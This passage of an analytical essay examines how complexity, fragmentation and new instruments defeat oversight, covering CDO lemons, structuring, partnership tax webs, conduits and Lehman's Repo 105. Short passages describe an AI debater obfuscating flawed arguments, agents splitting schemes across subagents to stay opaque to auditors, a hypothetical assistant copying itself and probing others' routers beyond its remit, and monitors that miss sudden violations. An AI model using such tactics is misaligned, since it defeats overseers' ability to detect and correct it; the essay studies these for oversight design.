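| What the bank sells | Lemon cost, unlimited buyer | Lemon cost, limited buyer |
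|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | n | n |
| All-or-nothing derivatives | nN/(M√D) (0.1n) | n√(N/M) (2n) |
| Senior tranches of CDOs | nN/(MD) (0.0025n) | n√(N/(MD)) (0.05n) |

A buyer with limited computing power does worse with all-or-nothing derivatives, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, than by buying the assets directly. With ordinary senior tranches, the same buyer bears twenty times the lemon cost of an unlimited buyer, but only a twentieth of the lemon cost of buying the assets directly. So only some derivatives can make the lemons problem worse. Arora and colleagues respond that insurance on a portfolio of debt is close to all-or-nothing in practice, since any loss can bring a downgrade and lawsuits. The gap between limited and unlimited buyers is also wider for CDOs built out of other CDOs. In the all-or-nothing version of these, an unlimited buyer's lemon cost is close to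 zero, while a limited buyer can lose a large fraction of the total value.

Buyers who know all this may assume that every portfolio contains a trap, which hurts honest sellers too. Arora and colleagues work through a case in which sellers value assets at 90% of what buyers do and a tenth of the asset classes are lemons. A seller who offers the assets directly loses 6.2% of the value of a lemon-free portfolio because of the hidden information. A single well-designed CDO cuts the loss to 1%. With many CDOs, the loss is about 2.3% if buyers can check for traps and 8.5% if they cannot, although these two figures depend on assumed payouts. Selling nothing would cost 9%.

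This weakens the unraveling argument, which works only if honest firms can easily prove their quality to sceptical readers. An honest seller of many CDOs has no direct way to do so, because computer scientists know of no simple way to prove that a graph lacks a dense subgraph.

A buyer who waits for the losses can sometimes find the trap. If lemons always default, the buyer can look for classes in which every asset failed and then check where the bank put them. But suppose the default rate can be anywhere from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in bad ones. Half the good classes then look like bad ones, and the bank can blame bad luck. Arora and colleagues showed that the trap can remain hard to find even after the losses. The proof needs a further assumption and a different kind of random graph, in which buyers might realise that something is wrong without being able to locate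 it.

### A structure that buyers can check

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) removes the problem by taking the choice of graph away from the seller. Checking an arbitrary graph for dense subgraphs may be infeasible, but mathematicians can construct particular graphs that provably have none, and the seller has to use one of these. The seller can still decide where each asset goes in the graph, knowing which assets are lemons. The buyer only has to check that the portfolio matches the prescribed graph, which is easy.

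Zuckerman uses *expanders*, graphs in which any small set of assets connects to nearly as many different derivatives as possible. Suppose each asset goes into ten derivatives and there are 20 lemons, so the lemons fill 200 places. In a sufficiently strong expander, at least 180 derivatives would contain exactly one lemon, wherever the seller put the lemons. That would leave the seller only 20 of the 200 places in which to cluster them.

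More generally, let each asset appear in d derivatives, and let δ be the difference in expected value between a good asset and a lemon. Suppose that for any placement of ℓ lemons, at least (d − Δ)ℓ derivatives contain exactly one lemon. Zuckerman proved that moving the lemons then changes the total expected value of any given tranche, summed over all derivatives, by at most Δℓδ. For an arbitrary graph, the simple bound is dℓδ. If a good asset in the example is worth one half on average and a lemon nothing, the two bounds are 10 and 100. The proof works because placement affects the total only through how many derivatives contain each number of lemons. The expander nearly fixes how many contain none and how many contain one, so most of the difference between any two placements cancels.

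The theorem covers more realistic assets than the original result. Defaults can depend on common causes such as the state of the housing market, and lemons can have some value. But it does not protect buyers from the loss that lemons cause when an honest seller places them at random, and it does not cover CDOs built from other CDOs.

The published guarantee is also weak at ordinary scales. Zuckerman gives a formula for how many lemons the known constructions can handle. If each derivative holds 100 assets and each asset appears in 1,000 derivatives, the formula improves on the simple bound for at most about sixty lemons, even in a market of a trillion derivatives. Most random graphs are better expanders, but proving that any particular one is good enough appears hard.

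Randomness that the seller cannot influence might be more practical. Arora and colleagues suggest that a trusted public authority could supply the random numbers, though they note that sellers often must meet other constraints when assembling a portfolio. Zuckerman warns against taking the random numbers from the current time, because a seller could try many different times and keep the most profitable result. Sellers might adopt a prescribed graph voluntarily to attract buyers, or a regulator might require it.

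### Hard problems without a dishonest seller

Structures can be too hard to evaluate even if nobody is hiding anything. An option is a right to buy or sell an asset at a set price on a set date, and the asset can itself be an option. Braverman and Pasricha's *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* proves that pricing such contracts is PSPACE-hard when the number of layers is unlimited, even for someone with a complete and correct model of the future. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The price of an option on an option depends on what traders will later believe about the underlying asset, so a pricing program has to run simulations within simulations. If each layer needs an accuracy of one part in a thousand, three layers require on the order of 10^18 queries to the model, and four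 require 10^24.

Networks of simple contracts can be just as difficult to check. After a financial shock, regulators need to know what fraction of its debts each bank can pay, which depends on what the other banks can pay. There is a fast way to calculate this if the banks owe each other fixed sums. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2017) adds credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a third party defaults, and proves that even deciding whether a consistent set of payments exists is then NP-complete. This means no fast general method exists unless P = NP. European stress tests cover more than a hundred banks, too many for regulators to try every combination of defaults.

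The difficulty comes from "naked" swaps, which pay out on a default even though the holder does not own the debt. If regulators banned these, a simple algorithm would quickly find an approximate solution. As with Zuckerman's graphs, restricting the form would make the whole structure possible to analyze. But both hardness results concern the worst case, so they show that some contracts and networks are intractable, not that typical ones are.

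AI safety researchers have met a similar difficulty in debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater divides a false argument into so many steps that its opponent knows there is a flaw but cannot find it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the second system assigns probabilities to the steps instead of having to locate the flaw. Their guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

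### How far the argument reaches

Computational hardness probably explains little of what buyers missed before 2008. Arora and colleagues note that rating agencies relied on simple simulations and did not look for dense subgraphs. Their shorter article also describes Abacus, a CDO sold by Goldman Sachs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman chose particularly bad mortgages with the help of a short-seller who stood to gain if they failed. Two banks that did not know how Goldman had selected the mortgages lost almost $1 billion. Goldman could have explained the selection to them in a sentence. Whether complex securities did worse in general is a separate empirical question.

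The theorem is also asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the market grows without limit. Arora and colleagues expect most of the effects to be significant once the quantities reach the thousands. But in the sizes they use to illustrate CDOs built from other CDOs, each rigged derivative needs 6√D lemons. It can hold that many only if D is above 36, which in their scheme requires more than 150,000 asset classes. In smaller markets, a determined buyer with modern computers might detect rigging that the theory treats as undetectable.

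Nobody has proved the densest subgraph assumption, so confidence in it depends on how long researchers have failed to find good algorithms and on links to similar problems. The best-studied of these is the planted clique problem. In an example with a million people, a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other, and someone then secretly picks a group and introduces all its members to one another. Chance alone produces groups of about 40 mutual acquaintances, so an exhaustive search could find a planted group somewhat larger than that. The known polynomial-time methods work only when the group's size is at least roughly the square root of the population, here 1,000. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, September 2026) reported that decades of effort had not broken this barrier, although it presented faster algorithms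 for groups near that size. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) reported that researchers have shown problems involving planted dense subgraphs to be at least as hard as planted clique for some ranges of sizes.

Some of the evidence that planted dense subgraphs are hard to find has become less secure. Many researchers judge hardness by whether simple formulas, known as low-degree polynomials, can detect the hidden pattern. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) uses this approach to derive a minimum running time for locating planted dense subgraphs. But *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a 2026 paper titled *The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false*. If the performance of these polynomials does not reliably predict what other algorithms can do, such bounds are weaker evidence of hardness, though the dense-subgraph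 problem could still be hard.

AI has also overturned a prominent hardness assumption. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The 1999 hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. A simpler refutation followed within a month, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm is still far from polynomial time, and that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true. These refutations don't give buyers a way to find planted dense subgraphs. But researchers had relied on the hypothesis for a quarter of a century, so the fact that people have long failed to find a fast algorithm for a problem is now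 weaker evidence that none exists.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms would reduce the lemon costs they calculated. An overseer would still need the complete graph to use such an algorithm. The detection methods they survey require access to everything the seller has sold, and buyers in the derivatives market did not have that access.

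## Splitting activity among many entities, transactions and agents

*Fragmentation* means dividing one activity among many entities, accounts, transactions or agents. Even if nobody withholds records from an overseer, the records can be so scattered that nobody collects enough of them to see the whole activity. Each part may also be too small to trigger a rule that would apply to the whole. If something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is accountable.

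### Staying below a threshold

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer can deposit $9,500 in cash on Monday and another $9,500 on Tuesday without lying to the bank. Unless a teller finds the pattern suspicious, the bank does not have to report either deposit, and the Treasury never learns about the $19,000.

In the payoff model, each added layer cut the chance of detection by the same fraction. With a reporting threshold, the chance of a report falls from near certainty to near zero once every part is small enough, and further splitting has no added benefit. For example, $100,000 can be split into eleven deposits of no more than $9,500 each, and making a deposit costs far less than setting up a company.

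Before 1986, federal appeals courts in several parts of the country did not treat such splitting as a crime. This caused problems in cases against people who laundered drug money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived manual for prosecutors. Congress responded by making the splitting itself an offence, known as structuring. The current law, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, covers anyone who structures, or helps to structure, a transaction with one or more banks to evade the reporting requirement. Offenders face up to five years in prison, or up to ten if they are also breaking another law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

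The justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) about whether splitting transactions deserves punishment by itself. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from playing blackjack. When he arrived with $100,000 in cash, an official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. The government did not argue that the cash came from crime.

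Five of the nine justices held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. They pointed out that people split payments for many reasons, such as fear that a bank's reports will attract burglars. They also cited an 1873 case in which the Court had said that a person could lawfully avoid a two-cent tax on cheques of $20 or more by writing two cheques for $10. The four dissenters replied that someone who knows about the reporting duty and sets out to defeat it is depriving the government of information it is entitled to. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not gathered evidence of what defendants knew about the law. Congress changed the law within the year, and prosecutors have since had to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the report.

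The two cheques for $10 lowered a tax, and anyone who looked at them could see how. Ratzlaf's cheques only kept the Treasury from learning about the payment. This concealment is the best reason to punish the splitting itself, because a prosecutor who first had to prove where the money came from would need the information that the splitting had destroyed.

Because the offence depends on purpose, it suits deliberate fragmentation but may miss fragmentation that a system learns because it works. Suppose a firm's cash-handling software learns by trial and error to keep deposits under $10,000 because they draw fewer questions. The Treasury loses the same reports, but a prosecutor might find nobody who meant to evade them. In November 1988, a few weeks after Ratzlaf bought his cheques, Congress also passed a rule that applies regardless of motive. It required banks to verify who is buying cashier's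 cheques with $3,000 or more in cash, and to count purchases made at the same time together. Under that rule, each of Ratzlaf's cheques would have left a record that the Treasury could ask for.

### Income that runs in circles

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, receives returns from nearly all business partnerships in the country but cannot trace all of their income. A partnership usually pays no income tax itself. It divides its income among its partners and reports each partner's share to the IRS, and the partners pay the tax. A partner can be another partnership, which divides its share among its own partners.

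In *Business in the United States*, Cooper, McClelland and colleagues (2016) tried to trace all partnership income for 2011 to the people and companies that owed tax on it. Five of the eight researchers worked at the Treasury, and the team had 3.6 million partnership returns and 25 million reports of partners' shares. But 20% of the income went to partners they could not classify, and 15% passed through circular structures, in which partnerships own parts of one another. Because some income fell into both groups, the two together came to 30% of the total, or $200 billion.

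Circular ownership among partnerships can make income hard to trace. Suppose partnership A gives half of its income to Ann and half to partnership B, while B gives half to Bob and half back to A. A dollar that A earns circulates until Ann has two-thirds of it and Bob has one-third. Anyone who knows the shares can calculate this split. But if B also runs a business, the forms alone do not show which business Ann's money came from. Partnerships may also divide different kinds of income and deductions in different proportions, so there may be no fixed shares to use in the calculation.

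Cooper and colleagues estimated that the untraceable income was taxed at 10.6%, compared with 15.9% for partnership income as a whole. This doesn't prove evasion, because the tax code itself provides several reasons why partnership income is lightly taxed, mainly that 45% of it is capital gains and dividends.

The structures have also become deeper. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined partnerships with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners. The number with twenty or more tiers of ownership rose from 36 in 2002 to more than 6,000 in 2019, or 31% of these partnerships. The average number of partners in a large partnership, counting all tiers, rose from about 56,000 in 2011 to 530,000 in 2012. IRS officials attributed much of that increase to a single large circle of businesses that formed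 in 2012.

Over the same period, the share of large partnerships that the IRS audited fell from 1.4% for 2007 to 0.3% for 2019, or 54 out of more than 20,000. Officials blamed their budget, and examination and collection staff had fallen by almost 30%. An average audit ended 1,090 days after the partnership filed its return, just inside the three years that the IRS has to demand more tax. Almost 81% of the audits changed nothing, more than double the rate for large corporations. Audits that did change a return lowered the partnership's reported income by $264,000 on average.

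Those results could mean that large partnerships mostly obey the law, or that auditors cannot work out what they do in the time available. In *The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures*, Hess, Black and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on which is right. They mapped almost every US partnership from 2013 to 2015 and scored each one for complexity, using measures such as the number of partners and the length of the ownership chain. About 80% were simple, with individuals as their only direct owners. Among partnerships that the IRS audited, the more complex ones were two percentage points less likely to be billed for additional tax, but their bills were larger. Audits of complex partnerships brought in about $20 for every dollar they cost, twice the return on simple ones. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's average, though GAO counted changes in reported income at large partnerships,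 while Hess and colleagues counted tax assessed on complex partnerships of any size.

They also examined why complex partnerships less often received a bill. They found little sign that sophisticated tax planners were escaping, since the pattern was not concentrated among partnerships with very wealthy owners or expert advisers. But audits of complex partnerships were more often either very short or very long, and many of the short ones ended with no tax due. Auditors with limited time may have given up on some cases and persisted with others, or they may have ended the short audits because they could soon tell that nothing was wrong. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because a breach that the structure hid completely would look the same as compliance.

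Audits have become rarer still. *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), by TIGTA, the inspector general who audits the IRS, defines large partnerships as those with at least $10 million in assets. It reports that their audit rate fell from 2.7% for 2011 to less than 0.1% for 2023, while the number of returns more than doubled. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy. 163 did not answer, and the IRS rejected the explanations of another 182. It audited none of the 483 over the discrepancy, because it was short of staff and the three years were running out. The unit that handles these businesses lost more than a fifth of its 1,079 employees in 2025. WNYC's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* reports that audits of partnerships fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025.

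Better audit selection has not yet solved the problem. The IRS used a machine-learning model to help pick 78 of the largest partnerships for audit, and later added four connected ones. Vien (2026) reports in *IRS examines a tiny percentage of large partnership tax returns* that 92% of the 36 audits completed so far led to no change.

The partnership evidence strongly supports the claim that fragmentation can make inspection too expensive for an overseer with a fixed budget. It is much weaker evidence that owners create complexity in order to avoid inspection. Partnerships can hide things, as Enron's did, but owners also add entities to limit liability or to suit the way the business operates, and most of the complexity is probably incidental. Still, the IRS's assessment, cited by GAO, was that advisers may believe partnerships face less enforcement, and that this may have encouraged people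 to use them to break the rules.

### Who answers for the whole

When many parties each own a small part of something, it may be impossible for any of them to look after it. In *Fragmentation Nodes*, the legal scholar Kathryn Judge (2012) examined this problem in the securitisation of home loans before the 2008 crisis. She called the structures that turned pools of loans into securities "fragmentation nodes", and found that their complexity made the financial system less stable by limiting transparency and flexibility.

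A hypothetical chain shows how quickly this happens. A bank that keeps a mortgage can read the borrower's file and agree to lower payments if the borrower falls behind. If instead 2,000 mortgages go into one security, a CDO buys slices of 100 such securities, and another CDO buys slices of 50 such CDOs, an investor at the end of the chain depends on as many as ten million mortgages. The investor shares each mortgage with many strangers, can't read the files, and has no practical way to agree new terms with a borrower.

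People can build such a chain without meaning to hide anything. Judge argues that disclosure will not be enough and that regulators should sometimes try to shorten the chain, for example by taxing transactions that stack one node on top of another.

Congress has tried a different approach with partnerships. Under the old rules, the IRS had to apply every correction to the individual partners' tax returns, which in effect meant auditing each partner. For tax years from 2018, it can generally collect the tax from the partnership itself and deal with one representative who has authority to act for all the partners. This makes someone answerable for the whole partnership without simplifying its structure, though a partnership may still choose to pass the corrections on to its partners.

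Splitting can also move responsibility openly. In the manoeuvre that American lawyers call the Texas two-step, a company facing mass lawsuits uses a Texas statute to divide itself in two. One successor keeps the business, while the other takes on the lawsuits and files for bankruptcy, which halts the suits and brings all the claims before a single court. Johnson & Johnson did this in October 2021 with its consumer subsidiary, which faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. LTL Management, the new company that took on the claims, filed for bankruptcy two days after it was created.

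This arrangement was not evasive structure, because everyone involved could see where the liabilities had gone and the benefit to Johnson & Johnson came from bankruptcy law. It does resemble the forty resin companies in one respect, since people with claims against a rich business faced a company that had almost no business. The claimants needed a ruling on whether the law allowed the manoeuvre, and better inspection would not have helped them. In January 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ordered the bankruptcy dismissed. Johnson & Johnson had promised to back LTL with funds worth about $61.5 billion, and the court concluded that a company with that much support was not in financial distress.

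### Which agent did it, and for whom

Courts could at least find LTL Management in a register, but AI agents may leave no comparable record. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household in 2030 that accepts its AI assistant's offer to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, federal agents come to the door because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, the other systems report that they kept within their instructions, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection.

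Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that an investigator would want to establish. *Thin identity* links an AI's action to the human behind it, much as banks must establish who their customers are. *Thick identity* separates one AI agent from another by finding units that persist over time and have stable, coherent goals. Without thick identity, a court could not identify the agent at fault in order to penalise it.

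Copying an agent makes it harder to penalise and harder to trace to its user. The copies start out identical to the original but come to have different tasks and memories, so it is unclear whether penalising one would influence the rest. If thousands of households run the same model, an investigator could also mistake one household's agent for another's. When agents are merged, what looks like one agent may combine models from several companies, so any of several people could be in charge of it. An agent that exists for only twenty minutes can't be questioned or penalised afterwards, and it can be linked to its user only if someone kept a log.

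Some legal scholars think thin identity is all the law needs. Jack Balkin has argued that the important question is how to divide rights and duties among the people involved. Arbel and colleagues reply that a capable agent may do harm in pursuit of its task without telling anyone. Penalising a user who could not have prevented that harm achieves little. They would rather let the law act on the agent's own resources, through companies that AI agents run and people own. The disagreement depends largely on whether agents have goals stable enough for penalties to change their behaviour, and the research that Hadfield and Koh cite gives some reason to doubt that today's models do.

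Thin identity would help a lot in many cases of fragmentation. If a competition authority knew that all forty resin buyers were acting for one manufacturer, it could make its case however many agents had placed the orders. Thin identity would help much less against pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high together, because each works for a different seller and the records would correctly show forty unrelated principals.

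Dividing the work finely enough also makes an honest subagent less of a threat to a scheme. If each of a hundred subagents places one order and has no information about the others, all of them can answer an auditor's questions truthfully without revealing anything useful. The auditor would have to question the agent that assigned the tasks, or find its records. Arbel and colleagues cite a model, Kimi K2.5, whose developer says it can direct up to 100 subagents, so this arrangement requires no new technology.

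### Every part passes, the whole fails

A group of agents can also break a rule that none of them breaks individually, without anyone planning it. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of the AI laboratory at the Spanish bank Santander describe how this could happen in lending. Banks usually test and approve each AI component separately, but many of their legal duties concern the results of the whole system.

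Their example involves two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has short credit histories, so the bank's estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Each component takes its estimate, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and approves anyone whose score is above a cutoff:

score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

Here λ measures how cautious the component is. Suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 0.5, the cutoff is 0.35 and λ is 0.3. The applicant with a long history has an uncertainty of 0.30, which gives a score of 0.41, so the component approves the loan. The other applicant has an uncertainty of 0.65, which gives a score of 0.305, so the component refuses. The component passes its check every time because the check tests only whether it treats equal scores equally, which it does.

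In the simulation, 200 such components received the same signal about the bank's losses, and all became more cautious over time. The difference in approval rates between the two groups grew from 0.05 to 0.41, yet no check failed. In a second version, a monitor tracked approval rates across the whole population and reduced the authority of some components whenever the gap passed 0.05. This held the gap at about 0.052, but the monitor could measure the gap directly and without delay, which no real monitor could do.

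The simulation offers only limited evidence about fragmentation, because every component uses the same formula and an auditor who compared the two groups' approval rates in any one component would find a gap there too. The failure comes mainly from a check that measures the wrong thing. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the example is mostly about shared signals and unequal data, and that it does not show agents strategically producing a joint result.

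They also list failures that do depend on the combination, including individually valid permissions that together allow something nobody authorised. For instance, a bank might allow one agent to read customer files, another to summarise whatever it receives, and a third to send emails to outside firms. A customer's details could then pass through all three and out of the bank without any agent exceeding its permissions. An overseer has to follow the whole path to see the breach, because checking each agent separately will not reveal it.

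Working out in advance who would be responsible for such failures may be infeasible. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite a proof that, when agents make a group decision in sequence, it is Π₃-complete to determine whether the procedure could produce an outcome for which no individual agent is responsible. Computer scientists believe Π₃-complete problems are harder than the NP-complete problems that arise in networks of credit default swaps. Like the results for those networks, the proof concerns the worst case. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues instead propose assigning a named person to each control beforehand and monitoring the population of agents as a whole.

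One monitor they propose compares the overall mix of the agents' decisions with the mix the bank expected. In a second simulation, it raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation, while a monitor that watched only for prohibited actions gave 12 steps' warning. But they designed the simulation so that harmless decisions shifted first. A system that went straight to the prohibited action would give no such early warning.

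De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues read fair-lending law as allowing a bank's liability to depend on the pattern of its decisions. The bank might therefore be liable for a gap that nobody intended and that no component's check detected. An offence like structuring would not apply, because it requires proof of a purpose and there would be none.

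## New financial instruments that change how a risk is classed or read

A new financial contract can change how the law classes an activity or how easily outsiders can judge it, whereas dividing the activity among many companies or accounts leaves each part much as it was. Before 2008, for example, banking rules typically required a bank that lent $1 billion to fund 8% of the loan, or $80 million, with shareholders' money, known as *capital*, so that shareholders would absorb losses before depositors did. A bank can avoid much of this requirement by using a contract that leaves it with the same risk but falls into a category with a lower capital requirement, even if the regulator understands the contract perfectly. Alternatively, the bank can package the loan into a security so complicated that buyers underestimate the risk and overpay, though this profit disappears once buyers can judge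 the risk correctly.

### Why people invent new instruments

In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, the economist Edward Kane (2011) described banking rules as part of a repeating cycle, in Hegelian terms. A regulation is the thesis, and avoidance and lobbying by banks are the antithesis. Regulators respond with a new rule, the synthesis, which becomes the thesis of the next round. In an earlier paper, *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane hypothesized that bank managers adapt faster than the agencies that supervise them. When markets and technology change quickly, the gap widens, and innovation can overwhelm traditional regulation.

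Merton Miller, a financial economist, argued in 1986 that regulation and taxes had been the main impulse behind the successful financial innovations of the previous twenty years. For example, the market for dollar deposits outside the United States grew partly because American rules capped the interest banks could pay at home.

On the rival view, new instruments mainly meet customers' needs. For example, a bank designs a contract that lets an airline fix the price of next year's fuel. The legal scholar Awrey calls this the conventional "demand-side" view, and argues that it helped keep American policymakers from seeing problems in the derivatives market between 1974 and 2010. But Kane also warned against explaining too much by regulation. In *Regulatory Competition and the “Generic” Financial-Services Firm* (1991), Kane wrote that technology, more than any change in the rules, had broken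 down the old boundaries between financial markets and between types of firm.

People probably create most instruments for mixed motives. One way to separate these motives is to look for places where customers had similar needs but the rules gave no advantage. Researchers could make this comparison for one of the largest markets in the years before the 2008 crisis.

### A guarantee in the right category

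By July 2007, *conduits* had sold $1.3 trillion of short-term debt, a larger market than that for US Treasury bills. In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) used rating reports on nearly every conduit to determine how the arrangement worked and who lost money when it failed.

In a simplified case, a bank sets up a separate company, the conduit, which buys $1 billion of highly rated loans and securities that borrowers will repay over three to five years. The conduit raises the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, mostly to money market funds. These IOUs usually fall due within a month, and the conduit repays them by selling new ones. The funds accept a low interest rate because the bank guarantees that they will get their money back.

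How much capital the bank needed depended on the wording of the guarantee. Under a *credit guarantee*, the bank had to pay whatever happened to the conduit's assets, so regulators required the full $80 million in capital, as if the bank still held the assets. Under a *liquidity guarantee*, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. American regulators regarded this as protection against a temporary shortage of buyers for the paper, and until 2004 they required no capital for it.

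Banks then defined default so that it would almost never happen before the paper fell due. Assets were typically in default only when their credit rating fell below investment grade or late payments passed a set level. Both tended to happen slowly, while half the outstanding paper fell due within 28 days. An investor who saw trouble coming could stop buying new paper, and the bank would have to repay the old paper in full. So in practice, a liquidity guarantee covered almost the same losses as a credit guarantee.

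Acharya and colleagues estimated that conduits earned about 0.1% of their assets a year, or $1 million in this example. Funding $80 million with shareholders' money instead of debt would have cost about $4 million a year more, so with a full capital charge the conduit would have lost $3 million. From 2004, American regulators required banks to hold only a tenth of that capital against liquidity guarantees. On the same assumptions, the extra cost would have been $0.4 million and the conduit would have made $0.6 million.

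The American rules on conduits went through Kane's cycle in less than three years. Enron had used similar vehicles to hide its debts. After it collapsed in 2001, the American accounting standards board began a review, and the growth of conduits stalled. In 2003 the board issued a rule that would put conduits back on banks' balance sheets unless someone else had agreed to bear the conduit's expected loss. Highly rated assets had rarely defaulted, so the expected loss was tiny. A bank could transfer it to an outsider by selling notes worth about 0.1% of the conduit's assets, or $1 million in the example, and keep almost all the risk of a severe loss. Citibank reported restructuring two conduits with $93 billion of paper this way. In July 2004 the banking regulators permanently exempted conduits from the full capital charge, even when they were on a bank's balance sheet, and growth resumed.

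Banks used conduits openly for regulatory arbitrage. Regulators set the lighter capital charge themselves, and the rating agency Moody's explained in a 2003 guide that a conduit let a bank finance its customers without holding extra capital. However, Acharya and colleagues thought that bank shareholders might not have fully understood the guarantees.

Banks seem to have sponsored conduits to reduce the capital they had to hold, although conduits also served customers by financing companies' unpaid invoices and giving money market funds somewhere to put cash. Spanish and Portuguese regulators required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and banks in those countries sponsored no conduits, even though their customers presumably had similar needs. Two countries are a small sample, but large American and European banks with less equity relative to their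 assets also made more use of conduits with liquidity guarantees. There was no such relationship for conduits with credit guarantees, which served nearly the same purpose but saved no capital.

The run began on 9 August 2007, when BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits had to pay on overnight paper rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. By December, investors had cut their holdings to $833 billion. Every investor with a credit or liquidity guarantee was paid, and only 2.5% of all conduit paper defaulted by the end of 2008, all of it under weaker guarantees. If the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, the sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, and outside investors lost no more than about $5 billion.

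The lighter charge had saved the thirty largest sponsors about $69 billion in capital, or 6% of their total, but exposure varied widely between them. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had guaranteed $12.5 billion of paper with $1.3 billion of capital, and on 17 August it became the first bank to need a bailout. Acharya and colleagues concluded that even the full 8% charge would not have covered every possible loss, but that banks would probably not have set up conduits if they had been required to hold that much capital.

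### Lehman's sales that were loans

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, used a contract it called Repo 105 to make its debts look smaller. The main account is *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), written for the bankruptcy court.

In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back, usually within days. Because the deal is in effect a loan, the firm keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records a debt. A borrower typically hands over about $102 of government bonds for every $100 of cash.

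The American accounting standard allowed a firm to record a repo as a sale only if it had given up control of the securities. A firm kept control if it received enough cash to pay substantially all the cost of replacing them, and the standard gave 98% to 102% as the typical range of collateral that met this test. Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100. Its accountants reasoned that $100 would not pay for substantially all of $105 of bonds, so Lehman had given up control and could record a sale. The lenders had generally not asked for the extra $5, which Lehman gave to get the accounting treatment.

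Lehman's reported leverage, the ratio of its assets to its equity, fell only when it used the cash from a recorded sale to repay other debts. Suppose a firm has assets of $200 and equity of $10, so its leverage is 20. It hands over $42 of bonds for $40 in cash, which it uses to repay other debt. If it records the exchange as a loan, its assets and leverage stay the same. If it records a sale, the bonds leave the balance sheet, the right to buy them back appears as an asset of about $2, and leverage falls to 16. Either way, the firm has to find $40 within days to buy the bonds back.

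Lehman did this on a very large scale at the end of each quarter, when it had to publish its accounts. Its net leverage, which leaves out certain assets and counts only tangible equity, fell by almost two points each time.

| End of quarter | Repo 105 in use | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
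| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Between those dates Lehman used much less. The total fell from $49.1 billion on 29 February 2008 to $26.2 billion two weeks later and $19.5 billion in mid-April. It was $25.3 billion on 13 May, then doubled by the end of the quarter.

Lehman began using Repo 105 in about 2001 but needed it more from mid-2007, when investors and rating agencies started pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage. Selling its property loans would have caused large losses and might have revealed that Lehman had overvalued the ones it kept. Repo 105 instead let it take easily sold government bonds off its balance sheet for a week. The day before one quarter ended, a manager wrote that the cost was irrelevant.

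Valukas concluded that the transactions' only purpose was to improve the published accounts, since Lehman could have borrowed against the same bonds more cheaply with ordinary repos. Lehman stated in its published reports that it treated all repos as loans. Its directors, regulators and the rating agencies told Valukas that they had not known about Repo 105 and would have wanted to. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, knew about the accounting policy.

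Lehman's managers also seem to have worried that a sudden jump at the end of the quarter would attract attention. Their internal rules required Lehman to keep some Repo 105 in use throughout the quarter and to limit the quarter-end amount to 120% of the daily average. Lehman did not follow these rules. Valukas found no business reason for the rules and inferred that they were meant to keep the transactions "under the radar".

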